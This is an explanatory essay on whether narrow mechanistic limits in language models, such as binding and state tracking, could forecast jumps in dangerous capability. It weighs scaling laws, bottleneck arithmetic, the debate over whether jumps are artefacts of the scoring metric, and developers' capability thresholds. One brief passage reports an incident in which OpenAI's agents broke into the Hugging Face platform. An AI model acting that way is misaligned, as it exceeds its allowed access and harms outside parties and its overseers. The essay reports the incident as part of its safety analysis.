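# Narrow mechanistic limits as leading indicators of capability jumps

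## What a leading indicator of AI capability would have to do

A leading indicator is a measurement that reliably changes before an event and so helps people forecast it. Economists watch building permits because builders apply for them months before houses go up. For AI, the events worth forecasting are new abilities in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, especially abilities that could cause serious harm. One proposal is to look for early signs in narrow limits, which are specific operations that a model performs badly for reasons researchers can explain by its architecture or internal mechanism. If one generation of models no longer had such a limit, an ability that depends on the same operation might appear in the next.

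Developers and governments need advance warning because some safeguards take a long time to build. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the examples of reliable protection against users who coax forbidden behaviour out of a model, and strong security against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

What developers can already forecast well is loss. They train a language model by having it predict the next piece of text over an enormous collection of writing, and loss is the average error of those predictions. It falls smoothly as computing power, data and model size grow, along curves that researchers call scaling laws. In the simplest form

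L = a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the computing power spent on training, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b). Developers fit the constants on small models and read off the loss of a large one before they pay for it.

Specific abilities are harder to predict from the loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. The paper compares the problem to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss over all text barely changes.

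Simple extrapolation also fails on many tasks other than addition. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Only some of the other 28 tasks showed a sudden breakthrough. On the rest, larger models did worse, or first better and then worse, or the results were very noisy or had no trend.

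### How a model arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of blocks, which many papers call layers. In each block, an operation called attention moves information between tokens, and a small network then transforms each token's list separately. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to next token is called a single pass.

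A standard transformer uses the same number of blocks however hard the question is. A few designs reuse their blocks, but usually within a set limit. Raschka, a writer on model architecture, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that sends its input through its 22 blocks twice. Each forward pass therefore takes 44 sequential steps, whether the model is answering a greeting or working on a hard proof.

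To write a longer text, the model adds each new token to its input and runs again. It can get past the fixed number of steps in each pass by writing down an intermediate result and reading it in a later pass. This written-out reasoning is called a chain of thought. A model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning can do far more sequential computation than one that must answer at once. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It does this with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts.

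Developers release models in generations, such as GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6. A new generation may bring more computing power and data, but it also brings changes in post-training, the further training that follows text prediction. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can leave models far apart in performance even when their initial training used similar computing power. A generation is therefore a somewhat imprecise unit of time. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of logic puzzles and generalization, rose from 7.8% to 99.9%. Raschka thinks Astra's strength comes mainly from better training methods and data, which would mean that most of the gain didn't come from the architecture.

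### Binding, state tracking and minimal pairs

Two narrow limits have received particular attention. One concerns binding, which means representing which attribute or value belongs to which object. Suppose an apple is in the red box, a key in the blue box and a coin in the green box. A model can't identify which box holds the apple if it represents only the objects and the colours, without their pairings.

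State tracking means working out the current state of something after a series of updates. Suppose a ball starts under the left of three cups. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right, then the left and right. The ball ends up under the left cup again, but working that out requires following it through the middle and right positions. The series of swaps can be any length, whereas a single pass through a model has a limited number of steps.

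Both operations matter outside puzzles. A person reading a computer program has to know which value belongs to which variable and how those values change as the program runs. Finding a security flaw often takes this kind of reading, which links the two operations to dangerous capabilities, at least in principle.

A model may pass a test of such an operation by using a shortcut, so researchers use minimal pairs, two test items that differ in one controlled respect, so that only a model with the tested ability reliably gets both right. For binding, one item could read "The apple is in the red box and the key is in the blue box", and the other "The key is in the red box and the apple is in the blue box". Both items ask which box holds the apple. A model that always picks the first box mentioned scores 50% when the items are marked separately, but zero when it must get both right. A model that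 guesses at random between the two boxes also averages 50% on the separate items, but gets both right only a quarter of the time.

### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

Four capabilities recur in discussions of severe risk: carrying out cyberattacks, helping people make biological or chemical weapons, automating AI research, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines and keeps running without human help. The list is not quite settled. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, while OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasion in 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI gives replication a weaker status than the other three. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it is one of the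 company's research categories, which are for risks that OpenAI understands less well or cannot yet test properly.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has decided in advance to require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have also served as a foundation for legislation, including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

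The thresholds describe what a model could bring about in the world, which makes them hard to turn into tests. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the lower weapons threshold applies to systems that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential. One way to meet the threshold for automated research is if the rate of AI progress doubles, or is expected to double, plausibly because of automation. If effective scale grew ninefold in a normal year, it would grow about 81-fold at double the rate. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This makes an indicator hard to validate, since there may be no clear date for the event it is meant to predict.

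Cyber capability is an unusually well-dated case. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after testing Astra over the previous few days, the company could not rule out the Critical level, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on September 1, and the model came out on September 3. The warning came 27 days before the release, but probably after Astra already had the capability.

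### Leading indicators, coincident indicators and components

OpenAI's tests of Astra were what economists call a coincident indicator, one that changes at the same time as the thing it measures. Astra scored 100% on one of them, ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Such tests are indispensable for deciding whether to release a model, but they offer little help to someone who wants a year's warning of a new capability. OpenAI did have an earlier sign. In February, six months before the Astra alarm, it had deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. But that didn't show whether a model would reach Critical in six months or two years.

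A component is an ability that the dangerous capability includes, as reading code is part of finding flaws in it. Karnofsky recommends that developers design cheap tests of prerequisites, because a model that fails one probably lacks the full capability too. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model has the full capability. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 10% chance of having some capability, and every capable model passes the component test. If 80% of incapable models also pass, a pass raises the estimate to only about 12%. If just 10% of them pass, it rises to about 53%. A failure is reassuring only if the component really is necessary. For example, a model that cannot track a long series of swaps in a single forward pass may do it easily in writing.

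A component also gives no warning if it is the last missing piece, because the capability arrives with it, and if it appears early, the date depends on the other pieces. To be a useful indicator, a component probably has to show up in small tests well before it is dependable enough for long, real tasks, and by roughly the same interval each time.

### Four requirements

A narrow limit can serve as a leading indicator only if it has a mechanism, gives lead time, produces few false alarms, and adds information beyond the general trend.

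The mechanism is an explanation of why the dangerous capability depends on the operation the test measures. Without one, a forecaster has only a correlation, and correlations of this kind are fragile. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of experiments that both used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. As loss fell, scores followed a clean curve in one set but both rose and fell in the other. The setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A forecaster who knows the mechanism has at least some idea which changes would break the correlation.

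The lead time needed depends on what has to happen after the warning. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, designed to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If those assessments came every three months and the safeguards took another two to install, the warning would have to come at least five months ahead. Google also plans to test more often, or to move the thresholds, if progress speeds up and its safety buffer becomes too thin.

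False alarms are expensive to act on, and after a few of them people start to ignore the indicator. In August 2026, after the Astra finding and a separate incident in which its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Those alarms were justified, but a forecaster who watches many narrow limits at once will get plenty that are not. With 20 independent limits, each with a 10% chance of giving way in any generation for reasons unrelated to danger, the chance of at least one false alarm per generation is 88%.

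The general trend is perhaps the hardest baseline to beat. Models have improved at almost everything, so almost any test score will have risen before any given capability appeared. Loss alone is already informative. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss have similar capabilities as long as the mix of training data stays the same, even when their architectures differ. Better extrapolation makes the baseline stronger still. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small network trained on the records of earlier models predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard curve. To be worth tracking, a narrow limit would have to improve on forecasts like these. A fair test would compare models with similar general scores and check whether the dangerous capability appears sooner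 in those that have overcome the limit.

Most proposed indicators of AI progress are general. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay written when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was new, lists wide adoption of AI agents and continued growth in data centre spending, among others. These may reflect the overall pace of progress, but they cannot show which dangerous capability is close.

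Researchers disagree about whether narrow limits can do better. Some argue that these limits give early warning, because a dangerous capability cannot appear until the operations it depends on work. Others argue that the choice of metric produces the apparent jumps, so a finer measure of the capability itself would show steady progress and a separate indicator would add little. A third view is that developers work around a limit with written reasoning, tools or extra training before they remove it, so the capability can arrive while the model still fails the narrow test.

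## The case for tracking narrow limits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network, come closest to making this case. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes predicting new capabilities among the field's goals. It cites evidence that networks learn some abilities in stages, and notes that models get better at using earlier parts of a text at about the time they form induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Its long-term hope is to "link small-scale mechanistic structure to larger-scale structure". Success would give companies more time to prepare safeguards and governments more time to write rules.

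In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why ordinary testing may not be enough. If a little more training can produce a new capability, testing a half-trained model reveals little about the finished one. But some mechanisms form before the behaviour they support, and in those cases "monitoring internals can flag the capability earlier than behavioural evaluation". They add that nearly all demonstrations so far are retrospective, although *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used tests registered in advance.

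These authors mostly write about what happens inside a single training run. Tracking narrow limits across model generations extends their reasoning, as do some AI governance proposals. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) suggest breaking each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities" and sorting these into zones by how close they are to a red line. Developers would report each precursory capability to government AI safety institutes as soon as they found it in internal tests. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that standards bodies agree on a common list of these capabilities. A precursory capability can be much broader than a narrow limit, and people can identify one without knowing its mechanism.

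### The weakest component

A complex task needs several operations to work, and the chance of completing it can't be higher than the chance of the least reliable one succeeding. When that operation improves, the success rate on the whole task can rise sharply because the other operations were already reliable. This looks like a jump in capability, although only one operation has changed.

In the simplest version,

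task success = q × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where q is the probability that the model performs the limited operation correctly, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for the other operations. Suppose there are four others, each at 0.95, and q is 0.05. The model completes the task about 4% of the time. Raising q alone to 0.95 brings that to about 77%. Making the other four perfect while q stays at 0.05 would bring it only to 5%.

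The jump depends on the other four operations already working reliably. If each worked only half the time, the same improvement in q would raise success from 0.3% to about 6%, and an alarm based on q would be premature.

The formula does not produce any lead time when the task uses the limited operation once. Task success then rises in proportion to q, so the narrow test and the full task improve together. Lead time appears when the task needs the operation many times, as when someone follows a variable through a long program. If it needs the operation k times and every use must succeed, q becomes q^k. With the other four components still at 0.95, task success is:

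| q | Used once | Used 10 times | Used 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.50 | 41% | 0.08% | about 0% |
| 0.80 | 65% | 9% | about 0% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 49% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 81% | 74% | 30% |
| 0.999 | 81% | 81% | 74% |

For the task with ten uses, the narrow score climbs from 5% to 80% before task success reaches even 10%. That interval is the warning. For the task with a hundred uses, most of the change comes after q passes 0.95, where a short test can hardly tell one model from another. (The same arithmetic applies to an answer made of many tokens, which is where the argument that jumps come from the metric begins.)

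Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around and ask how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate s. If each step succeeds with probability q, the answer is roughly

H = ln(s) / ln(q)

A model with q = 0.9 can complete tasks of about 7 steps half the time, one with q = 0.99 can complete about 69 steps, and one with q = 0.999 about 693. On a test of single steps, the last two models' scores differ by less than one percentage point.

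### Why a narrow test might move first

At q = 0.5, a model would complete the earlier task with ten uses about once in 1,250 attempts, so 100 attempts would have only an 8% chance of producing even one success. The model would very likely score zero on the broad benchmark, as it would at q = 0.05, but it would score about 50%, give or take five points, on a 100-item test of the operation itself.

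Narrow tests are also easy to run. A short program can generate thousands of cup-swapping puzzles and mark the answers, so a developer could test every saved copy of a model during training, whereas a realistic test of cyberattacks needs whole computer systems to attack and many long attempts. The results of a narrow test are easier to interpret too. A rise on a broad benchmark may come from more knowledge, better prompting or practice on similar questions, but a well-made minimal pair rules out many of these explanations.

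A forecaster can check whether an operation is the bottleneck before any model gets better at it, by giving the model the correct result of that operation and measuring how well it does the rest. In the worked example, success would rise from 4% to 81%. *STaD* (2026) uses a related method, adding help to a task to find where a model's reasoning first fails. On problems about dates and times, converting units and calculating with durations was a major bottleneck for three of the models but a minor one for a Qwen model. A limit that helps predict jumps in one developer's models may therefore be of little use for another's. On hard mathematics problems, the most common bottleneck was translating word problems, a much broader skill than binding or state tracking. The weakest component of a dangerous capability may be equally broad, with no known mechanism behind it.

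### Experiments on combining abilities

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied the effect in small diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Each picture contained one circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. They trained the models on four of the eight combinations and then had them generate the other four. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two attributes.

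Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the 4th pass through the training data, but the shapes stayed mostly red until the 10th. Around the 20th pass, the model could produce blue in combinations that differed from its training data by one attribute. Small blue triangles appeared quite suddenly around the 40th. Testing colour, the weakest component, on the easier combinations would have given about 20 passes of warning, but testing it on small blue triangles would have given almost none, because colour was the last attribute the model got right.

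The experiment is weaker evidence for the formula than it may seem. Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that three classifiers gave to the right shape, colour and size. This score is sensible because a picture must get all three right, but it makes multiplication part of the measurement. An average of the same three probabilities rose smoothly. The researchers also warn that their findings do not transfer directly to large models.

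They add a simple calculation. Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of learning each of n abilities at every time step, independently of the others, and never forgets one. The chance that it has all of them by time t is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.1, the model has a 65% chance of having any given ability after 10 steps, but only a 12% chance of having all five abilities in a set. After 30 steps, the chances are 96% and 81%, so the combined ability starts late and then nearly catches up. But this calculation treats all five abilities as equally hard, so a forecaster can't know in advance which will come last and would have to watch them all.

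Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* that the order in which an image model learns concepts depends on its training data. When they increased the contrast between red and blue, the model learned colour sooner; when they increased the difference between large and small, it learned size sooner. Changing the training data could therefore change which component a model learns last. They also found that a model could have an ability well before ordinary prompts revealed it. By adjusting the model's internal representations, they got it to draw a combination that it still failed to draw when prompted. Tests that rely on prompts may give late warning, so this is a reason to measure mechanisms directly.

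In the closest experiment to tracking a narrow limit, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024, *A Percolation Model of Emergence*) trained a small transformer on an invented language that had a grammar and rules about which things go together, so that a man could walk but a telephone could not. The model was producing grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps, and at around 1,000 it suddenly learned which subjects, objects and verbs fit together. Shortly afterwards, its scores jumped on two other tasks, unscrambling sentences and building sentences from given words. Lubana and colleagues suggest that researchers could design a test for structure shared across tasks and use it to infer when a separate training run will show the same jumps. But if the delay is equally short in large models, both changes may fall between two releases, and an outside observer would see them arrive together.

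Later in the same training run, the model began to accept pairings of things and properties that it had never seen together. The weakest-component formula does not describe this kind of jump. Lubana and colleagues explain it with percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join into one large network. With 100 things and 10,000 properties, the predicted threshold is roughly 1,000 of the million possible links. No single link is the weakest component, so a forecaster would have to estimate how many links the model has learned instead of testing one component.

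### Where the formula could fail

The formula assumes that the limited operation is necessary, that the model has no substitute route, and that the components succeed or fail independently.

If a model performs the task well but fails the narrow test, either the task did not require the operation or the model has found a workaround, such as writing down intermediate results or running a program. Researchers can tell which by retesting the model on the task without written reasoning or tools. A sharp drop in performance means the model was using a workaround, while steady performance means the task did not require the operation, perhaps because the model had memorised the answers.

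The q^k version also assumes that every use must succeed on the first attempt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse systems that check each intermediate result, keep it if it passes and otherwise retry the step. With a perfect check and up to R attempts, the chance of completing a step rises from q to 1 − (1 − q)^R. If q is 0.5 and the system allows five attempts, the chance of completing one step rises to 97%, and the chance of completing ten rises from 0.1% to 73%. The capability would then appear at a much lower q, and much of the warning would disappear. An imperfect check helps less, because retrying does not remove errors that the check lets through. If 1% of accepted results are wrong and the system can't repair them later, a chain of 100 steps is correct only about 37% of the time.

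Independence is easier to test. A researcher measures each part separately, multiplies the scores and compares the product with the score on the combined task. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) did this with pairs of school mathematics problems in which the second problem used the answer to the first. Cheaper models scored about as well as others on the ordinary problems but did much worse on the pairs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, joined problems from different areas of mathematics. A model that gets 80% of one kind and 70% of the other should get both right 56% of the time if the two are independent. They report that most reasoning models did not follow the paper's rules for combined questions, which cover both accuracy and the amount of reasoning.

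The departures do not all go the same way. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 got a squaring question right 38% of the time, but a question that combined it with a sum 50% of the time. According to the formula, a combined task can never be easier than any of its parts. If they sampled eight answers per question, as in their main tests, the difference is only one answer. Liu and colleagues found a larger difference across four DeepSeek models. Average success on the second of two unrelated problems was 36.2% when the prompt left out the first problem's answer and 57.2% when it included it. The prompts also differed in their instructions, so the added answer may not be the only cause. Even so, a component's score clearly depends on the setting in which it is measured.

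Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, a simple kind of state tracking. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then varied the number of mistakes in the conversation history, and the models did worse on later steps when it contained more. Models that reasoned in writing before answering did not have this problem. For the others, a test of one isolated step overestimates q for a long task.

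The formula sometimes fails because it leaves out an operation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested small models on chains of two facts, such as the country where *Hamlet* takes place and that country's capital. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single-fact questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined ones. The models typically erred by stopping at the intermediate answer, which is "Denmark" in this example. Multiplying the single-fact success rates predicts 100% on the combined questions, so the missing factor of 0.6 is the model's success rate at combining the facts.

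That factor may also be worth tracking. *Composition Collapse* (2026) measured it using only facts that the models could recall reliably. Qwen2.5-7B failed to combine them in 10.8% of cases and Mistral-7B in 16.7%, while Qwen3-8B, from the generation after Qwen2.5, failed in none of 360 cases. The test could not measure any further progress in that model, and the researchers then built harder tests and longer chains.

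## The case that sudden jumps come from the metric

The arithmetic behind the weakest-component argument also supports the view that sudden jumps come from the metric. A score that stays near zero until a model is almost perfect will jump even if the model improves steadily, and a forecaster can avoid being surprised by choosing a different score.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started the debate by collecting dozens of apparent jumps. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. One example was GPT-3's jump in arithmetic, and Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to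 5 × 10^23 did much better. Some prompting methods followed the same pattern. Asking for a chain of thought, for example, helped only models trained with more than roughly 10^23 operations.

Word in Context, one of the cases on the list, is a problem for anyone who forecasts from narrow limits. GPT-3 scored at chance on this test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers plausibly suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. But scaling up turned out to be enough, as Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without any such change.

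Wei and colleagues already suspected that the metric contributed to the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on the correct answer fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. They thought the metric did not fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

### How exact-match scoring produces a jump

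In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a mathematical model. They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token, so

p = exp(−loss(N))

and p climbs smoothly towards 1 as models grow. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the model gets a point only if every token is right. If errors are independent, then

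exact-match score ≈ p^L

A researcher could instead count how many tokens are wrong, which is roughly L(1 − p) and changes in proportion to p. For an answer of ten tokens the two metrics look like this:

| Probability of each token (p) | Exact-match score (p^10) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

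Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the formula produces curves that look much like the published jumps.

Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in another way. A model gets the point only when it assigns the highest probability to the right option. If the right option's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.24 to 0.28 over three model sizes while the strongest wrong option stays at 0.26, the three models score 0, 0 and 1 on the question.

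Small tests make the effect worse. A model with a low but nonzero success rate will usually score zero on 100 questions, as in the earlier example of a task with ten uses.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation on two kinds of arithmetic problem, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, using four models from the GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Exact-match accuracy jumped when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, and the improvement became smooth. They also generated more test problems, which showed that even the smallest models were above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. However, four models are not many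 for judging whether a curve is smooth, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

The researchers then surveyed BIG-Bench. If jumps are a property of models and tasks, they should appear under most reasonable metrics. Using a score that compares the total change across model sizes with the typical change from one size to the next, the researchers found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those metrics, since a widely used metric would account for many of the listed abilities even if it didn't cause jumps. As a more direct check, the researchers took tasks where LaMDA jumped on multiple-choice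 grade and found that the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, a squared error on the probabilities the model gives to the options.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also points out that BIG-Bench offers tens of thousands of combinations of task, metric and model family, so some will show a jump by chance.

In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly with size when measured by average error. When the researchers instead counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classify handwritten characters also improved smoothly when scored on single images, but seemed to jump when they had to classify a whole set correctly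 to get any credit.

These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, and probably did in several well-known cases. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that metrics explain every jump, and they say language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Forecasting without a mechanism

On this view, forecasters should measure something continuous, collect enough samples, extend the curve, and convert the result into the score that matters. They don't need to know anything about binding, state tracking or the inside of the network.

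The method has worked in some cases. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured success rates as low as one in 100,000 by sampling up to 100,000 answers to each question until one passed. They trained models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict how a 2.4-billion-parameter model would score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The prediction was 5.987% and the result was 5.990%. On Emoji Movie, a guessing task that researchers often cite as emergent, their prediction was 19% too high. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for the fit.

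Sampling takes a lot of compute, and measuring the loss on the correct answer alone takes less. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measured this loss on HumanEval, the school mathematics test GSM8K and the trivia test TriviaQA, where small and medium models score near chance. The loss was still informative, and plotting it against general loss put models of every size and training method on a single curve.

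Converting a continuous measure into a pass rate magnifies any error in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts p = 0.95 when the true value is 0.93. For a ten-token answer, the predicted score is 60% and the actual score is 48%, which may be close enough. If the task needs 100 correct steps, the predicted score is 0.6% and the actual score is 0.07%, so the forecast is too high by a factor of about eight.

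### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that a smoother metric doesn't always remove the jump. When models transliterated words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself had a large kink that broke the earlier trend. On some other tasks, several metrics that give partial credit rose sharply at the same model size. He agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the exact score, but he had not yet seen good evidence that one could.

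MMLU is another difficult case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them throughout training on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight improved from the start. Scores on the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and GSM8K in English and Chinese) stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size. On the two exams, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found jumps in this probability on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

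Du and colleagues noticed a problem with the Brier score, the metric that had removed LaMDA's jumps. Models' scores on MMLU improved even before their loss reached the threshold, but until then no model did better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. The models were only becoming less confident in wrong guesses. A smooth curve can therefore reflect progress on something other than the ability being tested.

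A loss threshold helps forecasters somewhat, because loss is easy to predict. But they learn where the threshold is only after a model has crossed it. Loss values also depend on the training data and on how the model splits text into tokens, so forecasters can infer little about one developer's models from a threshold of 2.2 in another's.

Hu and colleagues found a different kind of exception using their very fine measurements. If the success rate S follows the p^L model with smooth scaling, then

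log(−log S)

is a straight line when plotted against log N. They proved that if a task has several steps that improve at different speeds, the line bends towards slower progress, because the hardest step increasingly sets the pace. Yet on five of eight tasks that asked models to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples, progress accelerated. (On the other three, the smallest models didn't succeed once in 100,000 attempts.) Multiplying together many smoothly improving steps can't produce this. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model contains several circuits for a task, and that a faster-improving circuit eventually overtakes an older one. A curve with two circuits fitted better, but it also had more adjustable numbers, and nobody looked inside the models for the circuits. There were also only 20 questions per task.

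Some jumps may be partly due to chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that learned addition from different random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its training data. At many model sizes, most models were either good or bad at adding numbers longer than those they had trained on, with few in between. By choosing the seed, the researchers could make performance on the same task appear to improve smoothly or suddenly with size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms the effect in Pythia, a family of open language models, and reports sharp rises even in the probability of the correct token.

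This matters because a developer usually trains its largest model only once. Suppose 20%, 50% and 80% of runs end up in the good cluster at three successive model sizes. The average rises steadily, but 84% of developers who train one model at each size will see at least one sudden switch between clusters. A forecaster could predict how likely the next model is to have the ability, but not whether it will.

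Barez and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey of interpretability that the metric explains some reported jumps, but that sharp transitions also occur in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations.

### When the discontinuous metric is the one that matters

Wei also objects that people often care about the exact result. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is not much use to them. Snell and colleagues make the same point about policy. A computer attack either gets into the system or fails, and an exploit with 95% of its steps right may achieve nothing. Replacing the pass rate with a smooth metric doesn't make the real-world change any less sudden.

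The objection is correct, but it doesn't refute the advice to forecasters. They can track the smooth metric and still report the pass rate they expect, though they have to convert one to the other accurately. For long attacks, small errors in p become very large errors in the predicted pass rate.

Attackers can also retry. With a 1% chance of success per attempt and 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. A standard test with a few dozen attempts could easily record zero successes for a model that is already dangerous to a target that allows repeated attempts. Fine-grained measurement therefore helps assess the current model as well as predict later ones.

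### Telling a metric effect from a bottleneck

The p^L formula has the same shape as the weakest-component formula, in which the limited operation contributes q^k to the success of the task, so a sudden rise in the final score fits both. Scoring each step separately distinguishes them, with the correct earlier steps supplied so that one mistake doesn't affect the next measurement.

If the jump comes only from the metric, the steps should improve smoothly and more or less together. If it comes from a bottleneck, one kind of step should lag well behind the others, though an average can hide the lag. For example, in a ten-token answer, nine tokens might have a probability of 0.99 and one, which depends on binding, a probability of 0.05. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then 4.6%. The average probability is 0.896, and if every token had that probability, the chance would be about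 33%. If the difficult token improves to 0.95, the chance of an exact match rises to 87%, while the average rises only to 0.986.

The earlier check for a bottleneck, supplying the correct result of one step, also works here. When each of the ten tokens has a 0.8 chance of being correct, supplying one of them raises the score from 11% to 13%. In the binding example, supplying the difficult token raises the score from 4.6% to 91%.

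The two explanations can both be true of the same jump. A bottleneck may improve smoothly, in which case a narrow test of it is a continuous metric for the part of the task that matters most. The remaining disagreement is whether knowing the mechanism helps a forecaster choose that part in advance. Wei and colleagues suggested an experiment of this type in 2022, which would build a task from several subtasks, score each one as models grow, and see which one makes the whole task possible.

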